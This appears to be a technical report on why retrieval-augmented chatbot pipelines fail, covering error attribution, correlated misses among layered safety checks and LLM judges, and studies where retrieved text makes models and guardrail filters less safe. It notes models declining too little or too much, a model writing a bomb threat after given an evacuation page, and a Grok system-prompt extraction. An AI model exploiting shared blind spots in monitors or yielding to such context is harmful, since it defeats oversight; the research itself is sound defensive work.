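| E12 Incomplete answer | Confirms that a dividend reflected strong results, but does not explain how | 17 |
| E13 Misinterpretation | Asked for two defendants' sentences, gives one sentence and the other defendant's right to appeal | 178 |
| E14 Contextual misalignment (true, but beside the question) | Asked for the facts of a crime, gives the verdict and the sentence | 14 |
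| E15 Chronological inconsistency | Treats December 2021 as earlier than October 2021 | 3 |
| E16 Numerical error | Wrongly adds two figures and reports a debt reduction of $50 million instead of $30 million | 16 |

Misinterpretation accounts for about two thirds of the 272. Fabrication, the error people most often associate with language models, accounts for only 4% of all the wrong answers. The model was small (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters), so a stronger one might produce a different mix. The labels are also rough, since the software chose the same error type as the human annotators in only 40.3% of cases.

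The total of 272 may be too high. Among the errors that annotators also labelled, the software attributed 122 to the prompt and model. The annotators agreed on 62 of those and attributed another 40 to the retriever. One likely reason is that the software attributes an error to the model if the model received more than half of the chunks needed for the answer. If a question needs three chunks and only the one containing an exception is missing, the software still attributes the error to the model.

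Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, have a more careful way to decide whether the model had enough to work with. A question *Q* with context *C* has sufficient context if and only if

there exists an answer *A′* that is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*.

For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The test does not require the correct answer, so a pipeline can apply it while running. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as an automatic judge, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

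Joren and colleagues then looked at how models answered those cases, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without.

| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Declined with insufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

These are 2024 models and the samples are small, so the two kinds of error matter more than the exact percentages. A wrong answer in the first column points to the model or its instructions, because the passages could have supported an answer. In the last column, retrieval had already returned inadequate passages, and the model made things worse by answering anyway.

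Adding retrieved text can make models less willing to decline to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieval but 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of that change is desirable, since retrieval is meant to supply answers. But Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may also make a model overconfident.

Training a model to decline is difficult. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which paired insufficient context with the answer "I don't know". On one set of questions that require several facts, the model declined 11.8% of the time before training and 2.2% after, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

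The sufficient-context test can detect that the passages lack an answer, but not that they lack an exception which nobody reading them would suspect. In the leave case, the five chunks that reached the model support "16 weeks" as a plausible answer, so they would probably pass. An outdated handbook would pass too, because the definition is meant to allow contexts that contain a wrong answer. Someone who took "sufficient" to mean "complete" would wrongly blame the model for the leave answer.

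### How models use the evidence they receive

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for internal differences in how two 8-billion-parameter models produce right and wrong answers. They used circuit tracing, which estimates how much each internal state of a model contributes to later states and to the answer. This produces a graph whose nodes represent words at successive layers and whose edges represent influence.

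Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones on each of three question sets. The graphs of correct answers had longer chains of influence and more connections, and depended less on any single node. Incorrect answers relied more on the early layers, which suggests the model was matching surface features of the text instead of combining facts.

A second experiment mixed supporting passages with distracting ones. To measure how information moved between groups of words, Guo and colleagues added up the influence of every word *i* in one group *X* on every word *j* in another group *Y* at each layer:

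*A*(*X* → *Y*) = Σ *a*(*i* → *j*), for all *i* in *X* and *j* in *Y*

When the model answered incorrectly, the words of the question influenced each other less strongly, especially in the first eight layers, and more influence ran directly from the question to answer words that came from the passages. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model relying on text that resembles the question before it has processed the question's meaning.

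Correlations like these do not show what causes the errors, so the researchers also changed the model's attention while it was answering. In the early layers, they increased attention among the question's words and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the link between question and answer. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. The prompt, the passages and the model's trained weights were the same in both runs, so at least on the questions it got right only after the change, the model had received enough information to answer correctly and had used it badly.

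### Why "generator" is too broad a label

A model is at fault when it departs from a clear instruction, and a prompt is at fault when following it leads to a bad answer. By that standard, the fundraising example (E9) looks like the model's fault, since the prompt instructed it to admit when it did not know. In the crime example (E14), either could be at fault. The question asked for a summary of the facts, but the prompt required a concise answer with no explanation, and the model gave one sentence about the verdict.

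Leung and colleagues used the same prompt and model throughout, so their counts cannot settle such cases. Joren and colleagues compared several models with the same basic style of prompt, so the gap between 15.4% and 40.4% in their table reflects how different models respond to similar instructions. It does not show how well either model would do with better ones. The *New York Times* comparison instead examined how Grok's answers shifted when its prompt changed. Even the attention experiment is not conclusive, because a clearer prompt might have corrected the same 34 answers.

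Sometimes changing either of two components would fix the failure, so neither is the sole cause. A study that reports only that the "generator" was at fault does not show this possibility or help decide whether the deployer or the supplier is responsible.

A model's name can hide the same problem. In Scarso and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnonationalist claim in all 15 attempts on the web, but scored it 25 in all 20 attempts through the API. An evaluator who used only the web and one who used only the API would have reached opposite conclusions about whether Claude Opus 4.1 declines such questions. The difference could come from a system prompt, a filter or some other part of the service.

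### The post-processor

Leung and colleagues' pipeline had no post-processor, so their counts include no post-processor errors. Common post-processors include citation checks, safety filters and formatters, and each can fail by approving a bad answer or spoiling a good one.

A citation check compares the answer with the passage it cites. It should catch the invented history of Parkinson's disease, because no passage supports it. It could easily pass the answer about the crime, since the verdict and sentence were both real. It would pass "16 weeks" for the same reason, although that answer misleads the 15-hour employee. To catch that error, the check would have to determine whether the cited rule applies to this employee, which would require the rest of the handbook section as well as the five chunks.

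Checks that look for exact words can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Joren and colleagues compared searching for the exact reference answer with using a language model to judge the meaning. The exact search rejected "August 13, 1896" because the reference was "13 August 1896". It also accepted a wrong answer that contained the right title. On one question set, it approved 47.6% of Gemini's answers where the passages were sufficient, while the language model approved 67.5%. These methods were for scoring an experiment, but a citation check that searched the source for exact wording would have the same weakness.

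A stricter post-processor could block every answer that rests on insufficient context. Joren and colleagues advise against this because models often answer correctly from a mixture of partial evidence, training knowledge and luck. In their sample of questions requiring several facts, 55.4% had insufficient context, and Gemini still answered 49.5% of those correctly. For every 100 questions, the filter would remove about 27 correct answers and 28 that were wrong or already refusals. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and let the deployer choose how cautious to be. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10%. An employer might still prefer the strict filter, since an answer about leave that the handbook does not support is risky even if it is correct.

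Safety filters can remove correct answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose the handbook grants extra leave to victims of domestic violence, and an employee asks how to apply. A filter that blocks any text about violence would replace a correct and urgently needed answer with a refusal, even though the retriever, ranker and model had all worked correctly.

Formatters can change an answer's meaning, even though they are not supposed to. Suppose the model writes, "Most staff get 16 weeks. At 15 hours a week, you get 8." If a formatter keeps only the first sentence so that the answer fits in a phone notification, the employee again reads "16 weeks". A team that stored only the displayed text would conclude that the model had ignored the exception.

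Display problems can also look like deliberate policy. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, for its system prompt and was told that it could not be shown. When asked whether its instructions forbade this, the chatbot answered "Yes". Willison first reported that the prompt was being kept secret, then added that the cause might be a bug in the interface, which seemed unable to display the prompt's formatting tags. Another user obtained what looked like the prompt by asking Grok to write the tags differently. However, Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search, and Willison concluded that outsiders could not tell.

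## Why several safety checks can miss the same case

An employer whose citation check misses some wrong answers can add a second check. How much the second check helps depends on its accuracy and on whether it misses the same wrong answers as the first.

In the simplest model, all six components have to work for the answer to be right. If each works on 98% of questions and the faults are independent, the pipeline works on 0.98⁶ of questions, or about 89%. Real pipelines can do better, because a model sometimes answers correctly despite a retriever's fault. By contrast, a wrong answer gets past the checks only if every check misses it, so two checks that each miss 10% of wrong answers might together miss only 1%.

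Overlapping failures make a pipeline more reliable but make additional checks less useful. If all six components went wrong on the same 2% of questions, the pipeline would work on 98% of questions, instead of the 89% expected if they failed independently. If two checks missed the same 10% of wrong answers, the second would catch nothing the first had missed.

### The multiplication argument

The usual picture of layered protection is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes each barrier against harm in this model as a slice of cheese with holes that open and close at random. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up.

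If the holes really are unrelated, the joint miss rate of *n* checks is the product of their separate miss rates:

joint miss rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is 0.1, and nine of them add no protection.

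*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) applies the multiplication argument to business pipelines like the leave chatbot. A single check that catches 95% of unsupported answers still passes one in twenty, so the paper proposes several independent layers whose miss rates multiply. But it acknowledges that when the retriever has fetched a confidently worded but wrong passage, the model that writes the answer and the model that judges it may both accept the falsehood.

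Reason's model can account for this problem. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* explains that the holes include "latent failures", such as poor management decisions and flawed designs, as well as mistakes by frontline workers. One management decision can make a hole in the same place in several slices. For example, if nobody removes last year's handbook from the collection, every check that compares answers with the retrieved text may approve last year's leave entitlement.

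### The exact joint miss rate of two checks

For two checks, a short formula shows how much the overlap matters. For each case in a collection of bad cases, let *X*₁ be 1 if the first check misses it and 0 if the check catches it, and define *X*₂ the same way for the second check. The averages of *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the average of the product *X*₁*X*₂ is the joint miss rate.

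The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to AI safeguards and notes that the multiplication argument is the special case ρ = 0. If both checks miss 10% of bad cases, the product is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

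| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which many researchers would call weak, nearly doubles the number of wrong answers that get through. At a correlation of 0.43, 49 of every 1,000 wrong answers reach users, compared with 10 when there is no correlation.

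The same correlation can mean different amounts of overlap between two checks' misses, depending on how often each check misses. Suppose one check misses 5% of bad cases and the other misses 20%. The joint miss rate can't exceed 5%, which limits the correlation to about 0.46. A correlation of 0.43 then gives a joint miss rate of about 4.75%, so the weaker check catches almost nothing that the stronger one misses.

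### Cases that are hard for every check

Some cases are harder than others, and this alone is enough to make separate checks fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result.

For each input *x*, Eckhardt and Lee let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random do not influence each other, so the probability that both programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

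P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The multiplication rule gives only the first term on the right. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Keeping the teams apart therefore does not make their failures independent.

They illustrated the result with two similar coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each has a 0.5 chance of tails, but the chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance is higher because the coins share a condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

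The gap is larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's wrong answers are easy to spot and each check misses 4% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 64% of those. Each check then misses 10% of the wrong answers overall.

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.2% |
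| 3 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The first few checks catch the easy cases, so almost all the errors that remain are hard to catch. The "16 weeks" answer would be an extreme example. The five chunks lack the exception, so a tenth check that read only those chunks would be little better than the first at catching the error.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked through an assumed distribution of difficulty for programs that fail, on average, twice in 10,000 runs. Using five programs and a majority vote cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. They had no data on real programs to estimate the distribution, so these figures only show what could happen.

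#### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program separately from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

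Knight and Leveson then ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

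All the common faults in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the overlap. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

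Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They also warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed the experiment. Butler and Finelli later concluded more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that testing cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail, and that other arguments are too weak to make it an axiom.

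Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same cases. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the original specification from Knight and Leveson's experiment and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in programs from several companies' agents and in all three programming languages. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues traced some shared faults to the specification, which did not make clear how programs should compare certain angles.

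### What a model and its checks can share

The programs in these experiments all had the same job. A pipeline's checks usually have a different job from the model that they check, but the argument still applies. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lets *b*(*x*) be the probability that a builder makes an error on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that a checker misses it. The share of cases in which an error escapes is then

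P(escape) = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

If the chatbot's model tends to misread the same sentences as the checking model, their errors have positive covariance and more of them get past the check. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a particular model and check together, since the same check might be independent of one supplier's model and closely tied to another's.

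Ghanem lists six things that a builder and a checker can share. The examples below apply the list to the leave chatbot.

| Shared feature | How it could hide an error |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned the same false belief about part-time workers from public web pages |
| Base model | Both descend from one model and misread the same sentence |
| Supplier's training methods | The checker favours answers written in the style of its supplier's models |
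| Tools and context | Both read the same five chunks, and the exception is in neither one's input |
| Method of checking | Both rely on a language model's judgment, with no fixed rule to catch a slip |
| Standard of correctness | Both rely on the handbook, which is out of date |

Buying the checker from another supplier addresses the problem of shared training methods and, in part, shared base models, but the checker still receives the same five retrieved chunks as the model. This shared context may well be the most important of the three problems in a retrieval pipeline, because deployers usually give both systems the same passages.

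A team can test whether a model and a safety check fail independently by comparing the check's miss rate on the model's own errors with its miss rate on errors that someone else wrote. If the check misses 20% of the model's errors but 10% of the others, the ratio is 2. If the failures were independent, the ratio would be 1. The test works best when the two sets of errors are otherwise similar.

The same model can miss different cases each time it runs, because its output varies. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one run of an automatic check found 36–41% of 59 confirmed hallucinations. Three runs together found 71–80%, but only about 12% of the hallucinations they caught appeared in all three.

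If each run independently found 38% of the hallucinations, three runs would together find 76%, which is close to the actual total. The share found in all three runs is higher than the roughly 7% that independence predicts, but it rests on only five or six hallucinations. However, the auditors examined only questions that some version of the check had flagged, so the 59 hallucinations could not include any that every version missed, which are the cases that would show a shared blind spot. If another 59 had gone unnoticed, three runs would have found only 36–40% of the total. Measuring how often all the checks miss the same case requires bad cases identified without using the checks.

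### Rules and model judges on the same cases

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safety gates on 1,119 labelled actions of the kind an AI agent might attempt, including harmful ones such as destroying data or exposing passwords. Yang measured misses on the 560 actions that a gate should block. Because every gate judged the same actions, the results show directly how often gates missed the same harmful action. However, these gates check agents' actions rather than a retrieval pipeline, and Yang did not test them against an attacker who adapts to them.

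One gate was a rule layer of 174 text patterns that used no language model. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge read the proposed action without the accompanying human description, which often named the threat.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
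| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Pairing Opus with the rule layer worked better than pairing it with Haiku, even though the rule layer was less accurate than Haiku. Putting the two judges' figures into the identity for two checks gives a correlation of about 0.43.

#### Multiplication-equivalent layers

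To compare combinations with different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two checks is √(*p*₁*p*₂). The result is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate *g*, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, it is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), so the two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

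The value of *n* can exceed 1 even when the checks' misses overlap completely. In the earlier example, if the check that misses 20% of cases misses every case that the 5% check misses, the joint miss rate is 5% and *g* is 10%. *n* is then 1.3, even though the weaker check adds nothing. Yang therefore reports this minimum value of *n*, or floor, beside each result.

The gates could also send an action to a person for review. The table gives two sets of results, one counting these escalations as misses and the other counting them as catches.

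| Combination | Layers if escalations are misses | Layers if escalations are catches |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22–1.44 | 1.21–1.57 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.80–2.13 |

When escalations were counted as misses, the floors were 1.02–1.17 for pairs of judges and 1.01–1.09 for the rule layer with a judge. A rule layer and one judge gave more independent protection than all four judges together. Judges from different companies were not much better than judges from the same company. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges came to 1.26–1.34 layers.

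The way a team counts escalations can change how effective a check appears. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. It missed 1.4% if that person stopped all 47 and 9.8% if nobody did. The counting method would also matter for a leave chatbot that sends doubtful answers to a personnel department with no time to read them.

The good result for rules has several limits. Yang found no significant correlation between the rule layer and any judge, but planned tests did not establish independence, partly because the data left too much uncertainty. The project that built the rule layer also supplied the cases and had used most of them to tune or patch the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and infrastructure cases that they did not target. Every gate missed most cases of risky code from another team, and when the rules were paired with another gate, the overlap in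 their misses was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

The measurements also do not show why the judges miss the same cases. Case difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang estimated difficulty and counted escalations. The rest might come from something the models share, or from difficulty that the estimate did not capture.

### Three meanings of failing together

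Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people use "failing together" to mean three different things, and that a measurement of one can't be used as a measurement of another.

Two checks may be weak on the same kind of case without missing the same cases. Suppose both sometimes approve wrong answers about part-time staff, one when the question is about leave and the other when it is about pensions. A report that groups all questions about part-time staff together would show the same weakness in both checks, even though each might catch every wrong answer the other approves.

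Two checks may also miss the same input, as when both approve "16 weeks" for the employee who works 15 hours. The identity for two checks describes this situation, and Yang's experiment measured it.

Safety checks can also miss a bad case because they run in sequence, and an earlier check can change what a later one receives. For example, a filter might remove a chunk that looks unreliable but contains an exception the answer omits, leaving the citation check with nothing that contradicts the answer. Testing the two checks separately on complete inputs would not reveal this, so a team also has to test the assembled pipeline to measure what users face.

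Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for language models. Their failures overlapped, but no pair's failures clearly overlapped more than those from two runs of the same test on a model with no safeguards. Much of the overlap was explained by how difficult the cases were. In every comparison precise enough to be conclusive, the combined safeguards let through more cases than predicted from testing each one separately. These were adversarial tests of general safeguards, so the size of the effect may differ in an employer's chatbot.

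### How much a correlated check still adds

A second check still helps whenever it catches something that the first one misses, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note. If each check misses 10% of cases and the correlation between their misses is 0.43, adding the second cuts the overall miss rate from 10% to 4.9%. That may be well worth the cost, but a deployer that promised a 1% miss rate would still not meet its target.

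*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by twelve AI models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

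In Ron and colleagues' experiment, having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million cases. Voting worked best against unusually bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. But voting cannot remove a mistake that most of a group's members make. Safety checks have an easier task than voters because only one of them has to catch a mistake, but a mistake that all of them miss still gets through.

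The choice of a second check should depend on what it catches that the first one misses. Yang measured this by adding different gates to every possible set of three judges. When escalations counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 harmful actions that the three judges had let through, summed over the four sets, while a fourth judge caught 22. Counting escalations as catches narrowed the gap to 31 versus 21.

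A gate's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the judges. An extra package of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that the sets of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but caught nine that the judges had missed.

For the leave chatbot, another language model reading the same five chunks would probably add little. A check that retrieves the whole handbook section might find the exception. A simple rule might also catch the error by holding back any leave answer when the question mentions weekly hours and the cited passage does not. The rule alone would miss most errors, but it covers a case in which the citation check is weak.

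Checks with deliberate differences of this kind can in principle miss the same case less often than independent checks would. If two checks each miss 10% of bad cases but never the same ones, their correlation is about −0.11 and their joint miss rate is zero. Ghanem credits the idea to the software researchers Littlewood and Miller, who showed that forcing teams to use different methods could make failures coincide less often than chance would predict.

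Each additional check can also block correct answers. Two checks that each wrongly block 5% of correct answers will together block between 5% and 10% of them, because either check alone can block an answer. For example, the weekly-hours rule would also block the correct answer "8 weeks" if the cited chunk did not specify whom it covered. An employer has to compare the correct answers lost to a new check with the errors that only that check catches.

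## How components that meet their specifications produce an unsafe answer

A pipeline can give an unsafe answer even when every component meets its specification. A safety test on one component may not predict how it behaves in the assembled pipeline. Each designer may expect another component to do the checking. A new defence may also change the input an existing component receives.

### Safety tests on a model alone

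Developers mostly test a model's safety by asking it harmful questions without any documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) examined whether the results hold when the model works with retrieved text. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. In the second case, they told the models to use only those paragraphs. They used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers.

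Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it was unsafe in all 16 risk categories, up from 7.

Dangerous documents explain only a small part of the drop in safety. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five retrieved paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and the models still became less safe.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With at least one unsafe document |
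|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Weighting Llama-3-8B's two rates by how often each kind of retrieval occurred gives its overall rate:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About four fifths of its unsafe answers therefore came from safe documents.

An and colleagues tested three possible causes: the model's own safety, the documents, and the model's skill at using documents. The model's own safety mattered, since the ranking of models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same with retrieval. The documents also mattered, even when harmless. A single paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse.

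The third cause explains why Gemma-7B seemed unaffected. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. Its rate of unsafe answers was low partly because it failed to find information, so it would be a poor choice for a leave chatbot.

In a sample of the unsafe answers, harmless text led to harmful advice in two ways. Sometimes the model repurposed the text, as when it used a document about police GPS trackers to advise on evading pursuit. In other answers, it added knowledge from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not prepare a model for summarising sources, but they did not test this.

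Testing a model without retrieved documents can also exaggerate a danger. The researchers searched for wordings that would make Llama-3-8B answer questions it normally refused. Most of the wordings that worked without documents failed once the pipeline added retrieved text.

#### Newer models

The most recent of these models date from 2024. Two studies from 2026 found the same effect in some, but not all, newer models.

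*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests, with and without real web pages, and scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page and 2.25 with a page that argued against the harmful behaviour. Seven of the eight models scored higher with such a page, though the increase was statistically reliable in only five. One model refused to write a bomb threat until it received a page of evacuation instructions for fire wardens, then wrote a detailed threat. Pages on unrelated subjects did not have this effect.

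The increase was much smaller in most of the commercial models. It was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models. Documents that contained the harmful answer increased harmful answers in all five, but documents that were merely on the same topic clearly did so only in Qwen-2.5-7B.

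The two studies agree more closely on the three models they both tested than their headline results suggest. Qwen-2.5-7B became much less safe in both studies, while Gemma-3-12B did not in either. Llama-3.1-8B became slightly less safe in the first study but not in the second. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model, and neither study covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. A deployer would have to test its own model with its own documents.

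The order of steps can also matter. Keeping the model, page and request the same, Nawal and colleagues compared fetching the page after reading the harmful request with fetching it beforehand. The average score was 2.66 when the model read the request first and 2.44 when it fetched the page first.

#### Safety filters

Retrieved text also affects the filters meant to stop harmful answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models by having them judge harmful questions with and without harmless Wikipedia text attached. Adding the text changed the verdict in about 11% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the models judged answers instead of questions, about 8% of verdicts changed. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 64% of those changes were for the worse.

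The same retrieved documents could make a model more willing to answer a harmful question and a filter more willing to approve the answer. Testing the model and the filter separately, without documents, would miss this. The documents can affect the filter only if the deployer includes them in its input, but a citation check requires them.

#### Why separate approval is not enough

No amount of testing components separately can establish that they are safe together. Suppose one chunker writes dates with the day first and another with the month first, and two rankers read dates in the same two ways. Each chunker works with the matching ranker. But the month-first ranker would read the day-first chunker's "03/04/2026" as 4 March instead of 3 April, and might prefer an outdated rule as a result. Safety is therefore not a property of each component separately. If it were, the two matching pairs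 would show that all four components were safe in any combination. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses an argument of this form to prove that the safety of a group of AI agents does not follow from the safety of each agent.

### Who assumes what

A component's assumptions are the conditions under which its designer expects it to work. The table shows plausible assumptions for the leave chatbot, which told a 15-hour employee "16 weeks" when the right answer was 8 weeks.

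| Component | What its designer assumes | Who would have to ensure this | What that component actually guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunker | A later component will restore any context that a chunk has lost | Retriever or ranker | A selection of chunks, with their text unchanged |
| Retriever | Each chunk makes sense without its neighbours | Chunker | Chunks of 128 tokens with a 25-token overlap |
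| Ranker | The model will notice if five chunks are not enough | Model | A direct answer based on the chunks it receives |
| System prompt | The chunks include every exception to the rules they state | Ranker | The five highest-scoring chunks |
| Model | A later check will stop an answer that omits an exception | Post-processor | Agreement between the answer and the five chunks |
| Post-processor | The five chunks contain everything relevant to the question | Ranker | The five highest-scoring chunks |

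No entry in the last column satisfies the assumption in its row. Three of the assumptions are also circular because the ranker's designer relies on the model, the model's designer on the post-processor, and the post-processor's designer on the ranker. Each designer could reasonably say that the pipeline had a safeguard against missing exceptions, but would be referring to someone else's component.

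#### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to find such gaps. They describe each component *i* by an assumption *A*ᵢ about its input and a guarantee *G*ᵢ about its output. The component meets its specification if

*A*ᵢ ⇒ *G*ᵢ

which means that the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The agent's designer assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent will stay within the authorised limit. If the policy service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can pay out too much without breaking its specification, because the specification requires nothing when the assumption is false.

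For a chain of *n* components, a proof that the final answer is safe needs three things:

- the documents and the question satisfy *A*₁;
- each guarantee satisfies the next assumption, so *G*ᵢ ⇒ *A*ᵢ₊₁;
- the last guarantee, *G*ₙ, is enough to make the answer safe.

In a retrieval pipeline, a component may depend on several earlier ones, whose guarantees must together satisfy its assumptions. If those guarantees don't cover every assumption, the proof fails, though the answer may still be right by luck. The same pipeline would correctly tell a full-time employee who asked about parental leave "16 weeks", so a team could run it for months without noticing the gap.

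The leave chatbot also fails the third condition, because an answer that agrees with the five chunks can still be wrong for the person who asked.

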